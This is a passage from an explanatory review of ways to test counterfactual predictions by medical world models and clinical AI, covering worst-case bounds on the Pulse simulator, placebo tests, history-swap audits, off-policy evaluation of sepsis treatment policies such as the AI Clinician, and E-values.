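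2. They started Pulse from the recorded condition of real patients, gave the simulated patients the chosen treatments, and averaged the quantity over those whose simulated course fitted the group.
3. From the other 11,094 real patients, they calculated the lower and upper limits for the same average.
4. They added a margin for chance to the simulated average and to each limit. The margins came from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for samples of any size if the outcome has known limits.
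5. They rejected a prediction if it was still outside the range after allowing for both margins.
6. They made the threshold stricter to account for the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5%.

The first step produced 721 choices, each with a lower and an upper limit to test, for a total of 1,442 hypotheses. The team ran 26,115 simulations to test these hypotheses and rejected 85 of them. It also repeated the process with Manski's original bounds, which ignore how a patient's condition develops.

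| Quantity | Rejected with the new bounds | Rejected with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Calcium in the blood | 5 of 88 | 0 of 46 |
| Glucose in the blood | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in the arteries | 3 of 70 | 0 of 46 |
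| Bicarbonate in the blood | 2 of 90 | 1 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |
| Oxygen pressure in the arteries | 0 of 78 | 1 of 46 |

Neither method rejected any hypotheses about heart rate, breathing rate, diastolic or mean blood pressure, or blood acidity. In total, Manski's bounds rejected 22 of 690 hypotheses (3%), about half the rate of the new bounds (6%), but they detected an error in oxygen pressure that the new bounds did not detect.

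For each quantity, the errors were in one direction. Pulse's averages were too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. This can help developers decide what to repair and doctors decide which outputs to distrust.

Some of the errors may come from Pulse's starting values rather than from the way it simulates fluids and vasopressors. The tested version lets its user set a simulated patient's initial heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure, but it starts temperature and blood chemistry at default values. Only 2 of the 85 rejections involved a quantity that the user could set. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because it checks only the final prediction.

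The margins for chance made the test cautious, especially in small groups, where only large errors could lead to a rejection. At the strictest threshold, the margin is 23% of the distance between the assumed limits for a group of 100 patients and 7% for a group of 1,000. When the team instead calculated the margins by repeatedly resampling the data, the number of rejections rose from 85 to 281. Resampling gives narrower margins, but its guarantee against false rejections is only approximate.

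### Why a close match can mislead

Comparing a simulator's patients directly with real patients who received the same treatments can give the wrong verdict on its predictions. In one of the cases Cornish and colleagues found, they compared Pulse's bicarbonate predictions for two combinations of treatments and patient group. Pulse's averages were closer to the recorded averages for the first combination, so a direct comparison would have favoured that prediction. However, it was outside its permitted range after one hour, while the prediction for the second combination stayed within its range for all four hours and may have been correct.

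The result for glucose was similar. In each of two combinations, the simulated readings were spread much like the real ones, and the two pairs of graphs looked almost identical, but the test rejected Pulse's prediction in only one combination.

The conclusions differ because a direct comparison leaves out the patients who received other treatments. If 95% of a group followed the treatment series, the other 5% can barely change the average, so even a small gap between the simulated and recorded averages may prove an error. If only 30% followed it, those patients may have differed from the rest of the group, so even a large gap doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

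The method assumes that the simulator's future patients will resemble the patients in the records. If an illness or its usual course has changed since 2012, a prediction that failed on the old records could be right today, and one that passed could be wrong. The choice of groups was also somewhat arbitrary, and the paper suggests that software could search for groups in which a simulator is likely to fail.

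### Questions with a known answer

Fan and colleagues note that a model's comparison of treatments rests on assumptions that cannot be verified by measuring its accuracy under the care patients actually received. A tester can examine such comparisons more directly by changing the treatment and seeing how the prediction changes. The correct change is usually unknown, but in some cases the prediction should stay the same. Researchers call a test that uses such a case a negative control or a placebo test.

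*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), a study of social media, uses two such tests. The first estimates the effect of the messages on how much people posted overall, which the researchers did not expect to change. The estimate was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.75). The second estimates the "effect" of the messages during periods in 2023 before anyone had sent them. A clear effect then would have meant the method was measuring some other difference between the groups.

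Both ideas also apply to medicine. A drug prescribed in May cannot have changed a patient's blood pressure in April. If a model predicts different April readings depending on whether the patient received the drug, it has learned a difference between patients who receive the drug and those who don't, and that difference may also be distorting its predictions for June. Laudy suggests checking that a simulator is equally accurate for two identical placebos, or for the same treatment in two different periods.

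A model can pass a negative control and still be badly wrong, because the control detects only faults that also affect the control outcome. For example, a hidden factor that influences a patient's risk of dying in June may have had no effect on blood pressure in April, so a control that uses the April blood pressure could miss it.

### The campaign model that predicted more visits without advertising

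One model passed its placebo test and then failed a simpler check. *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (Wang, 2026) studied online advertising for a prescription heart drug in the United States. The records covered 147,173 patients and showed how many advertisements each received every week. The model used these records to predict when a patient would visit a specialist or start the drug.

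The model's forecasts were accurate. Given four weeks of data, it predicted the number of new prescriptions by the end of the year to within 2.9% and the number of specialist visits to within 7.5%. Wang then used both this model and a simpler one built from decision trees to predict how many of the patients would visit a specialist if they received more or less advertising from week four onwards.

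| Future advertising, compared with the records | Wang's model: share who visit | Simpler model: share who visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 63.2% |
| A quarter | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Half | 31.0% | 31.4% |
| The same | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Double | 31.1% | 32.5% |
| Four times | 31.6% | 36.4% |

In the records, a patient's advertising stops after they visit a specialist. The models therefore learned that a patient with no further advertising was probably about to make a visit, and they applied this pattern when Wang removed the advertising from everyone. This is why the first row wrongly implies that advertising stops most people from seeing a specialist. Cutting the advertising to a quarter did not have this effect because the input still marked the same weeks as active, whereas removing it entirely erased those marks.

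For the placebo test, Wang quadrupled a type of advertising that hardly anyone received. The prediction changed by less than 0.01 percentage points, as it should have. But the test could not have exposed the fault, because it did not alter the marks for active weeks.

The accuracy test did not reveal this problem either, and the problem may even have made the forecasts more accurate. In that test, Wang gave every model a record of the advertising each patient later received. Advertising stopped after a visit, so this input contained a clue to the outcome. The clue does not explain the whole result, because the simpler models had the same information and predicted prescriptions less accurately. But it would not be available for a forecast made in real time.

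Unlike a refutation by Manski's bounds, this one depends on outside knowledge. The advertising records do not show that the 89% is wrong. Readers reject it because they are confident that advertisements for a heart drug do not keep people away from specialists. That confidence is reasonable here, but many medical questions are harder. If a model predicted that patients would do better without a certain drug, the prediction might be the same kind of mistake, or the drug might actually be harmful.

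Wang recommends that simulators warn users when a scenario goes beyond the data, and suggests limiting this simulator to between a quarter and double the recorded advertising. Within that range, the model's prediction hardly changes. This could mean that the amount of advertising has little effect, or that the model has failed to learn its effect. We cannot tell which from the records, because the campaign chose whom to target. Wang says that claims about the effect of advertising need an experiment.

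### Changing one setting or the whole treatment

A tester who wants to change a treatment has to decide what counts as one change. A ventilator, for example, has settings for the oxygen level, the air pressure, the breathing rate and the volume of each breath. *Intervention Granularity Matters* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this decision affects a model's answer. This group did not write the campaign study.

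The analysis began with 945,707 hours of intensive-care records. Some entries appear only with the treatment they belong to. For instance, twenty dialysis settings appear only in hours when the patient was on dialysis. If a tester gives one of those settings to a patient who is not on dialysis, the input describes a situation that never occurs in the data, and the model's answer is a guess. Other edits make the input contradict itself. The records list each drug that raises blood pressure and also a combined dose for all of them, so if a tester deletes one drug without recalculating the total, the two no longer match.

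The audit does not show that a treatment's settings always appear together. In 66% of the hours that patients spent on a ventilator, the records show the ventilator but none of the five settings the team studied. An input with only one setting may therefore be realistic for some treatments, and the team acknowledges that such inputs occur for ventilators.

The experiment used Clin-JEPA, a world model that reads a description of the patient's last 24 hours and predicts a numerical summary of the next hour. For each of 1,019 occasions when a patient went onto a ventilator, the researchers found the most similar patient among the other cases. They copied that patient's ventilator settings into the input, first one at a time and then all together, and left the rest of the input unchanged.

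Copying one setting moved the prediction by 3.0% to 4.2% on average, depending on the setting, and copying all five moved it by 4.8% to 6.6%. Copying all five had the larger effect in 71% to 89% of the comparisons. It also changes more of the text, but a difference remained after the team adjusted for how far each edit changed the model's numerical representation of the treatment.

So someone who changes one setting may conclude that the model is insensitive to ventilation, when it responds more strongly to the full description. This is useful to know when running such tests, but it does not show which response is correct. The experiment measured how far the prediction moved, not whether the simulated patient got better or worse. Wang and colleagues state that a larger response shows only that the model distinguishes the full configuration from its parts.

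Removing the treatment from a model's input altogether gives similarly limited evidence. *PatientWM* (2026) describes a model of intensive-care patients with an AUROC of 0.80. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score falls to 0.61 without information about treatments and to 0.55 without the order of past events, so the model clearly depends on both. But knowing the treatment can improve a forecast simply because doctors give it to sicker patients, as the pneumonia model's reliance on asthma showed. The whole improvement could come from this clue, and the model could still be wrong about what the treatment does.

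### Giving the model another patient's history

If a model makes almost the same prediction regardless of the patient's history, it is predicting for an average patient. One way to check for this is to replace the history with another patient's and see whether the prediction changes.

*ReLMem* (2026) describes a system that predicts which medications a patient will receive, using the current visit and a stored summary of earlier visits. In 300 test cases, the researchers replaced each patient's summary with one from another patient, with the same number of visits where possible. The accuracy score fell by about 25 points out of 100, compared with about 52 when they removed the summary entirely. The patient's own history matters, but roughly half of the summary's benefit did not depend on whose it was.

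Even a large fall in accuracy after swapping in another patient's history does not prove that a model has learned much about the individual, because the other history may mislead the model, for example by suggesting that a shrinking tumour is growing. In *Patient, Place, Prior (P3)*, Gu, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore also run the model with the histories of many other patients, average the predictions, and check whether the patient's own history gives a better prediction than that average.

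One such audit tested a model for women with breast cancer who receive drug treatment before surgery. The model uses two early MRI scans to predict a numerical summary of the scan taken just before the operation. It starts from a simple statistical forecast and adds a correction from a neural network. The audit changed only the information given to the network. Each row of the table shows how much the patient's own information reduced the error in the area of the tumour, where the average error was 0.52.

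| Comparison | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own scans instead of another patient's | 0.0015 | 0.0001 to 0.0029 |
| Own map of the tumour's location instead of another patient's | 0.0010 | 0.0001 to 0.0019 |
| Own scans instead of the average over 409 patients | 0.0008 | −0.0007 to 0.0022 |

The correction works better with the right patient's scans (first row), but the interval in the third row includes zero. The data therefore do not establish that her scans are more useful for the correction than the average pattern. All the differences are also tiny, at most 0.3% of the error.

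This result does not show that the model ignores the individual patient, because the simple forecast it builds on also uses the patient's own scans, and the audit left that forecast unchanged. The comparison included only 87 patients, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers had also used these patients while developing the model, so they present the results as descriptive.

Gu and colleagues limit their conclusions to forecasts and say that treatment effects need a separate study design. Passing their audit would show that a model uses a patient's history to predict what happens under the treatment she received. The model could still be wrong about how she would have responded to a different treatment.

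### When passing a test is informative

Passing a test is good evidence only if a wrong model would probably have failed it. When the test is whether a prediction falls within worst-case bounds, narrower bounds make it harder to pass. If 1% of patients received a drug, the bounds on survival with everyone on the drug are 99 points apart, and almost any prediction passes. If 95% received it and 80% of them survived, the bounds are 76% and 81%. A model that predicts 78% is then at most 3 points from the truth, apart from sampling error. This result requires no assumption about why doctors chose the drug.

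We can learn very little from the same records about how many patients would have survived if nobody had received the drug. Suppose 60% of the 5% who went without it survived. Overall survival without the drug could then be anywhere from 3% to 98%, and the drug's effect could be anything from a loss of 22 percentage points (76 − 98) to a gain of 78 (81 − 3).

That range is 100 points wide, as it always is with two options. The range for the drug is as wide as the share of patients who didn't receive it, the range for no drug is as wide as the share who did, and the two shares add up to 100%. The range for the effect also always includes zero, because every patient might have had the same outcome either way. So worst-case bounds can refute a model's survival figures for each option, but they can never refute the claim that a drug makes no difference on average.

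Counterfactual predictions concern the action that was not taken. When doctors nearly always treat a certain kind of patient the same way, a model can pass a strict test on the usual treatment and a test on the alternative that almost any prediction would pass. A developer who reports that a model passed should give the width of the range of passing predictions for each treatment.

These bounds also cannot distinguish the mild and drastic models of the 60% and 50% trial, because both models predict the same survival rates.

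A pass is hard to interpret. In the Pulse study, none of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate was rejected. Pulse may simulate heart rate well, or its errors may have been too small to detect given the width of the ranges and the margins for chance. Cornish and colleagues did reject some hypotheses where only about 30% of the patients counted had followed the treatments, so the tests could still detect errors when the ranges were wide, but only large ones.

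An analyst can make the test more demanding by adding an assumption. In the first example, where 70% of patients received the drug, if doctors assume that between 60% and 90% of the untreated patients would have survived on it, the range shrinks from 56–86% to 74–83%, and the model that predicted 60% now fails. Its developer can reply that the doctors' assumption is wrong, but that reply would not help the model that predicted 90%, which fails even without the assumption. The strongest assumption is that the untreated patients would have survived on the drug at the same rate as the treated ones, which reduces the range to a single figure, 80%.

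## Estimating accuracy from records of past decisions

Worst-case bounds need no assumption about why doctors chose a treatment, but they are often too wide to be useful. An analyst who assumes that the records include every confounder can use the same data to estimate a single figure for a model's accuracy under an action, or for how patients would fare under a new treatment rule. Many favourable published results for models that recommend treatments depend on this assumption.

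### Reweighting the patients who received the action

Suppose a model predicts each patient's risk of a heart attack without treatment. We can check its predictions only against the outcomes of untreated patients, and doctors leave mostly low-risk patients untreated. Imagine 1,000 patients, half at low risk and half at high risk. Doctors leave 80% of the low-risk patients and 20% of the high-risk patients untreated. The model's squared error for a patient is the squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a heart attack, 0 for none). This error averages 0.05 for low-risk patients and 0.20 for high-risk ones.

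The untreated group contains 400 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, so its average error is 0.08. If all 1,000 patients had gone untreated, the average would have been 0.125. The analyst can recover this figure by weighting each untreated patient by 1 divided by the probability that such a patient goes untreated. A low-risk patient then counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and a high-risk patient as 1/0.2 = 5, so each risk group represents 500 people.

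Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Assessing model performance for counterfactual predictions*, give the general formula for the error ψ under an action a:

ψ(a) = E[ I(A = a) / P(A = a | X) × (Y − μ(X*))² ]

A is the action taken, and I(A = a) is 1 if it was the action in question and 0 otherwise. X stands for the patient's recorded characteristics, Y for the outcome, and μ(X*) for the model's prediction from X*, the characteristics it uses. The formula gives the right answer under three assumptions:

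- Consistency: a patient who received the action had the outcome that the action would have produced if someone had imposed it. This fails if "the drug" in the records covers several doses with different effects.
- Conditional exchangeability: there is no unmeasured confounding.
- Positivity: there is overlap, so every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the action.

The formula doesn't require the model to be a good one, so it can measure the error of a poor model too.

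In practice the analyst has to estimate P(A = a | X), and may get it wrong. A doubly robust estimate gives some protection by using a second model to predict the error for every patient, then correcting that prediction with the weighted errors of the patients who received the action. Suppose the second model wrongly predicts an error of 0.05 for everyone. The 100 untreated high-risk patients have errors 0.15 higher than predicted, and each counts five times, which adds 75 in total, or 0.075 for each of the 1,000 patients. The estimate rises to 0.125, which is correct. If the predicted errors are right and the weights are wrong, the corrections average zero and the estimate is still correct. If both are wrong, the estimate is usually wrong too. Neither this method nor weighting alone protects against a confounder missing from the records.

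The correction can be large. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023), a retitled version of the same work, tested models of heart disease risk for people who don't take statins, which lower cholesterol. Corrected squared errors were 30% to 50% higher than uncorrected ones. A model trained with similar weights did worse than an ordinary model in the actual population, but better in the hypothetical population without statins. A developer who chose between them by accuracy in the actual population would therefore have picked the worse model for predicting risk without statins.

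Sometimes calculating the weights requires information that isn't available when the model is used. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) gives the example of a child-abuse hotline, where the content of a call influences the decision to investigate but existing software can't process it in time for a risk score. Developers often drop such information from training too. If agencies helped the families at highest risk, a model trained this way on the families who got no help underestimates the risk of leaving a family without help. Coston and colleagues instead train one model on everything recorded, then train a simpler one to reproduce its predictions from what is available during the call.

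For treatments that continue over time, *Prediction under interventions* (2023) drops patients from the calculation once they stop following a given treatment plan, and gives more weight to similar patients who stay on it.

### The g-formula

An analyst can predict the missing outcomes instead of reweighting patients. For a single decision, the g-formula averages the outcomes predicted for everyone in the population under the action.

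Meijerink, Penning de Vries and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, apply a version of this method to proton therapy, a more precise form of radiotherapy than the usual photon therapy. Their case study uses synthetic data and simplifies a real Dutch setting. All 750 patients with head and neck cancer treated between 2007 and 2017 received photons, and a model learned from their data to predict difficulty in swallowing six months later. In 2018 and 2019, 93 patients received protons. The analyst uses the model to predict each of these patients' outcomes with photons, based on the photon plan that staff drew up before choosing the treatment, and subtracts the predictions from the observed outcomes.

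Meijerink and colleagues point out two likely errors. Photon planning has improved, so the old model probably predicts too many complications, which makes protons look better than they are. The model also omits how far the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, so it may predict too few complications for the patients chosen for protons. These errors work in opposite directions, and the comparison does not show which is larger.

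For a sequence of decisions, the g-formula works forward one step at a time. Suppose the rule is "give fluids, then a vasopressor if blood pressure is still low", and a third of patients still have low pressure after fluids. Of these, 60% survive with a vasopressor, while 90% of the other patients survive without one. Survival under the rule is then (1/3 × 60%) + (2/3 × 90%) = 80%. Running a world model forward under a treatment rule is the same kind of calculation, with a neural network supplying the figures for each step.

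Long sequences require a further assumption, that a patient's current state contains everything relevant about the past. The analyst can then combine steps from different patients. This needs less data, but an error at one step carries over into the next.

### What happens to the data over five decisions

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new decision rule would perform from data gathered under a different rule. Its best-known method, importance sampling, extends the weights above to a sequence. At each step, it divides the probability that the new rule would choose the recorded action by the probability that doctors would choose it, then multiplies these ratios together:

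w = π_new(a₁ | s₁)/π_doctors(a₁ | s₁) × π_new(a₂ | s₂)/π_doctors(a₂ | s₂) × …

Here a is the action at each step, s is the patient's state and π is the probability of choosing the action. If the new rule picks a single action in each state, the numerator is 1 where the doctor did the same and 0 otherwise, so one disagreement gives the whole record a weight of zero. The table shows how many of 10,000 records would remain if doctors chose the proposed action one time in five at every step.

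| Number of decisions | Records that match throughout | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 400 | 25 |
| 3 | 80 | 125 |
| 5 | About 3 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 9.8 million |

With five decisions, if three patients matched and all survived, the estimated survival rate would be 3 × 3,125 / 10,000 = 94%. If a fourth patient also matched and survived, the estimate would be 125%. There is also a 4% chance that no patient matches. These estimates would average out to the true survival rate over many hypothetical datasets, but a hospital has only one dataset.

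Weighted importance sampling divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% but introduces some bias. In the example, the estimate is the survival rate of the three matching patients, so a single death would lower it from 100% to 67%. Analysts measure the lost information by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. Doubly robust estimates, which also exist for sequences, vary less, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that their performance still depends on the effective sample size. Some researchers add clinicians' guesses about the missing outcomes, which helps only if the guesses are good.

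Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this loss for sepsis. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy for making a sequence of decisions that maximises a reward, here for survival. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received every treatment that the learned policy would have chosen. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay involves fewer decisions on which the policy and the doctors could differ. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched every treatment for only 167 patients.

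The patients whose treatment matches a policy also differ from the rest. One form of weighted importance sampling ranked never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy the team tried, including the doctors' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards that estimate, and they were less ill to begin with. Predicting outcomes with a learned model gave estimates that were too high, reaching 70 for the learned policy on a scale where saving every patient would score about 50 at ordinary lengths of stay. The doubly robust estimate used the same model, and Gottesman and colleagues warn that this makes it too high as well.

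### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known case, a system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. The team developed this system, the AI Clinician, on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III. It sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 dose combinations every four hours, with a reward of 100 for survival and a penalty of 100 for death. The team built 500 versions, selected one by weighted importance sampling, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The team concluded that the value of the system's treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

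The AI Clinician study also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations, and rose as doses moved further from them. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found that this pattern can be meaningless. In their sepsis data, mortality also rose with distance from the doses of a random policy and of a policy that never treats. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses seems to match the treatment of patients who survived.

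The AI Clinician's figures fit this explanation. In the test hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the system would have given them 30% of the time. Therefore, at least 53% of the time, neither the doctor nor the system chose a vasopressor. The two agreed closely on the vasopressor dose 58% of the time, so in at least nine-tenths of those cases both chose none.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that giving no drugs had scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that when a patient died despite good care, the evaluation counted the death against the doctors but not against the AI Clinician if it would have treated the patient differently. They also objected that blood pressure can collapse and recover within one four-hour period,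 which makes it look as if a doctor gave a vasopressor to someone with normal pressure. Their reconstruction of the system recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They said the reconstruction showed little about the original because it used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They agreed that the no-drug estimate came from the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action. When the team used its model to simulate the doctors' own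 decisions, predicted mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%.

The objection about the reconstruction is fair, but the other replies don't solve the main problem. A 5% share may be enough to learn from in one state, but if each of five decisions had a 5% share, only about 3 records in 10 million would match all five. The simulation tested predictions of what happened under the doctors' decisions, not under the AI Clinician's. A policy can also recommend more vasopressors than doctors do and still get its score mostly from patients who needed none. The reply itself describes off-policy evaluation as very difficult and says the system is "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

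The data from the 128 other hospitals show that the result isn't peculiar to one hospital, but they don't establish that it is correct either. If sicker patients receive more treatment at every hospital, the same method will make the same mistake in all of them.

### Later treatment policies

Later systems scored higher than the AI Clinician, but their scores were no more trustworthy. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) introduced AI Clinician II, which beat both the original and the doctors on three kinds of off-policy estimate. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) deliberately did not use such estimates. It noted that a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients would score very well, because doctors rarely withhold it and the deaths of treated patients would get almost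 no weight. In 2023, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study of how clinicians respond to the AI Clinician's advice, still described reliable benchmarks for these policies as elusive.

*Smart Imitator* (2025) shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. Its best policy scored 20.4 by weighted importance sampling, against 9.4 for the doctors, but its effective sample size was 860, against 37,915 for the doctors. Of two rival policies, one had the lower estimated mortality, 14.8% against 16.0%, but the other had the higher score, 12.8 against 3.5, from an effective sample size of 80.

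Some recent studies include validation in other hospitals. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained and tested a policy for steroid treatment on 3,070 patients and validated it on 372 from another database. In both groups, the policy had a higher expected return than the doctors, and patients with higher expected returns survived more often. That link with survival would also appear if the expected return mainly reflected how ill patients were. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three options: a standard vasopressor alone, or with one of two additional drugs. It used doubly robust estimates and a second database. Far more patients match each option than when software chooses among 25 options every four hours.

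### CaMeWM and the limits of support

Restricting a model to treatments that doctors sometimes gave to similar patients is a more direct response to missing overlap. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeWM*, build this into a world model for liver cancer. It compares two versions of a procedure called TACE, in which doctors inject chemotherapy into the artery that feeds the tumour and then block it. One version uses a mixture of three drugs, and the other uses small beads that release a single drug. The model works in four steps:

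1. It estimates how likely doctors were to choose each version for the patient, from a scan and eight clinical measurements taken before treatment. It excludes any version with a probability below 5%.
2. For each remaining version, it generates eight possible follow-up scans.
3. A survival model uses each scan to predict how long the patient would live, counting only the first 36 months.
4. The model recommends the version with the longer average survival, after subtracting a margin for how much the eight predictions vary.

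The data came from 79 treatment episodes, 50 with the drug mixture and 29 with beads. Each patient's recommendation came from models trained on other patients. The team estimated the value of the recommendations with a doubly robust method that used recorded survival and none of the generated scans. An unrealistic scan could therefore lead to a bad recommendation but could not inflate that recommendation's estimated value.

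Average survival within the 36 months was 103.6 weeks under the treatments patients received and an estimated 113.2 weeks under the model's recommendations, a gain of 9.6 weeks (95% interval 0.6 to 18.1, effective sample size 37.4). The largest weight was only 2.66, mainly because there was one decision with two options. Long sequences of decisions can produce weights in the thousands.

Both versions of the procedure had enough support in every case, so the 5% rule had no effect on these patients, and the study doesn't show how well the rule works when a treatment is rare. The model's recommendation matched the recorded treatment in about half the episodes. Since only the other half would have changed treatment, an average gain of 9.6 weeks overall implies an average of about 19 weeks for those who switched. That is a large gain for switching between two versions of one procedure, which is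 reason to suspect a hidden difference between the groups.

The gain is relative to the care patients received. Judging by how often they agreed with the doctors, three of the four rival methods effectively recommended beads for everyone, and the comparison above does not show whether CaMeWM would do better than that simple rule. The survival predictions were also weak, scoring 0.615 for ranking patients by survival, where 0.5 is chance. Gao and colleagues state that the results depend on having measured all confounders and that no other hospital has tested the model. They also state that a generated scan is a sample of what might happen to similar patients, not the scan a particular patient would have had.

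### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Since nobody can check that the records include every confounder, analysts ask how badly that assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. Take again the drug that 70% of patients received, of whom 80% survived, and suppose that 67% of the untreated patients survived. If 80% of the untreated patients would also have survived on the drug, treating everyone would save lives. The conclusion reverses if a hidden difference between the groups would have lowered their survival on the drug by more than 13 percentage points, to below 67%. Doctors can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

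A common summary is the E-value, the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, after adjusting for the recorded factors, to account for the entire result. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its reciprocal.

OVISS, a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients discussed in the clinicians' guide *ABC'S of AI*, used reinforcement learning to decide when to start the vasopressor vasopressin. The study projected that following the model would reduce the odds of death by 19% (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and death to explain away this benefit. When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, which here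 is 0.90. Its reciprocal is 1.11, so the E-value is 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27. The result is fragile because a doctor's unrecorded impression of how ill a patient is could easily be that strongly related to both the treatment and the risk of death.

A high E-value can be misleading too. Rhee (2026, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*) trained policies to choose among six drug combinations for 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Importance weighting would have reduced the effective sample to 0.21% of the patients, or about 94, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards from the final outcome and learns to predict the result of each action in each state. The policy appeared to outperform doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37.

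The evaluation had scored patients by their disability after three months. Rhee then scored them by the difference between that disability and the level predicted from their condition on admission, with a similar correction for early deterioration. The advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). When disability was measured after one year, the same change reduced the advantage from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

A prediction made on admission is the same whichever treatment follows, so subtracting it should not change the true difference between two policies. The drop suggests that the original evaluation had credited the policy for differences in how ill patients were. The drop does not prove this, because the corrected score also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a good recovery. Rhee estimates that the correction may also have removed about a quarter of any real benefit.

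The E-value did not reveal the problem because it concerns factors missing from the records. Severity was in the records, but the evaluation had handled it badly. Rhee's version of the E-value also depends on the estimated gain divided by its standard error, so a tiny gain gets a high E-value if the estimate is precise. Even before the correction, the gain was only about 0.06 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6.

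Rhee proposes that studies of this kind report fitted Q-evaluation, an effective sample of at least 10%, an E-value, a test with corrected scores, confirmation by another method and a check that results hold across subgroups. The list comes from experience with one registry, and Rhee leaves validating it elsewhere to future work.

### A model that stays accurate while it harms patients

Records gathered after a hospital starts using a model can be even more misleading, because the model has influenced the treatments in them. In the radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital withholds treatment from the patients whom a model predicts will die soonest, who would have benefited most from it.

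Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When all 200 receive radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group are alive after six months, and the model predicts exactly these rates. The hospital then stops treating the fast group, and only 20 of them survive.

| | Everyone treated | Fast group untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
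| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| The model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Thirty more patients die, yet the model gets better at ranking patients by risk. Checking calibration, by comparing predicted survival rates with actual ones, would reveal a change, because the model predicted 50% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the new model correctly predicts 20%, which makes withholding treatment look even more justified. If a model's predicted rates remain correct at every level of risk after deployment, and the mix of patients is unchanged, using the model has neither raised nor lowered average survival at any of those levels.

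Reweighting can't correct the new records, because nobody in the fast group receives radiotherapy any more and there are no treated patients to count more heavily. The old records have no untreated patients. Comparing the two periods would show the fall in survival, provided nothing else had changed at the hospital, but only after the patients had died.

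## Tests in simulated worlds where both outcomes can be run

A simulator can produce the outcome of the action not taken, which real records always lack. A tester runs a simulated drive in which the car keeps its speed, resets everything to the same starting point, and runs the drive again with the car braking. The second run shows what would have happened if the car had braked, so the tester can hide it from a model, have the model predict it, and measure the error.

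The two runs must be alike in everything except the action and its consequences. If the simulator uses random numbers to determine when a pedestrian steps into the road, the tester has to reuse those numbers, or the second run will show a similar drive instead of the same one.

### Three runs of the same drive

The developers of several driving world models, including Vista, say that their models can make counterfactual predictions. They usually give the model the video up to a certain moment and a different path for the car, and let it generate the rest. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, call the result a direct prediction and test it in CARLA, an open driving simulator. (This group did not write the vasopressor study.)

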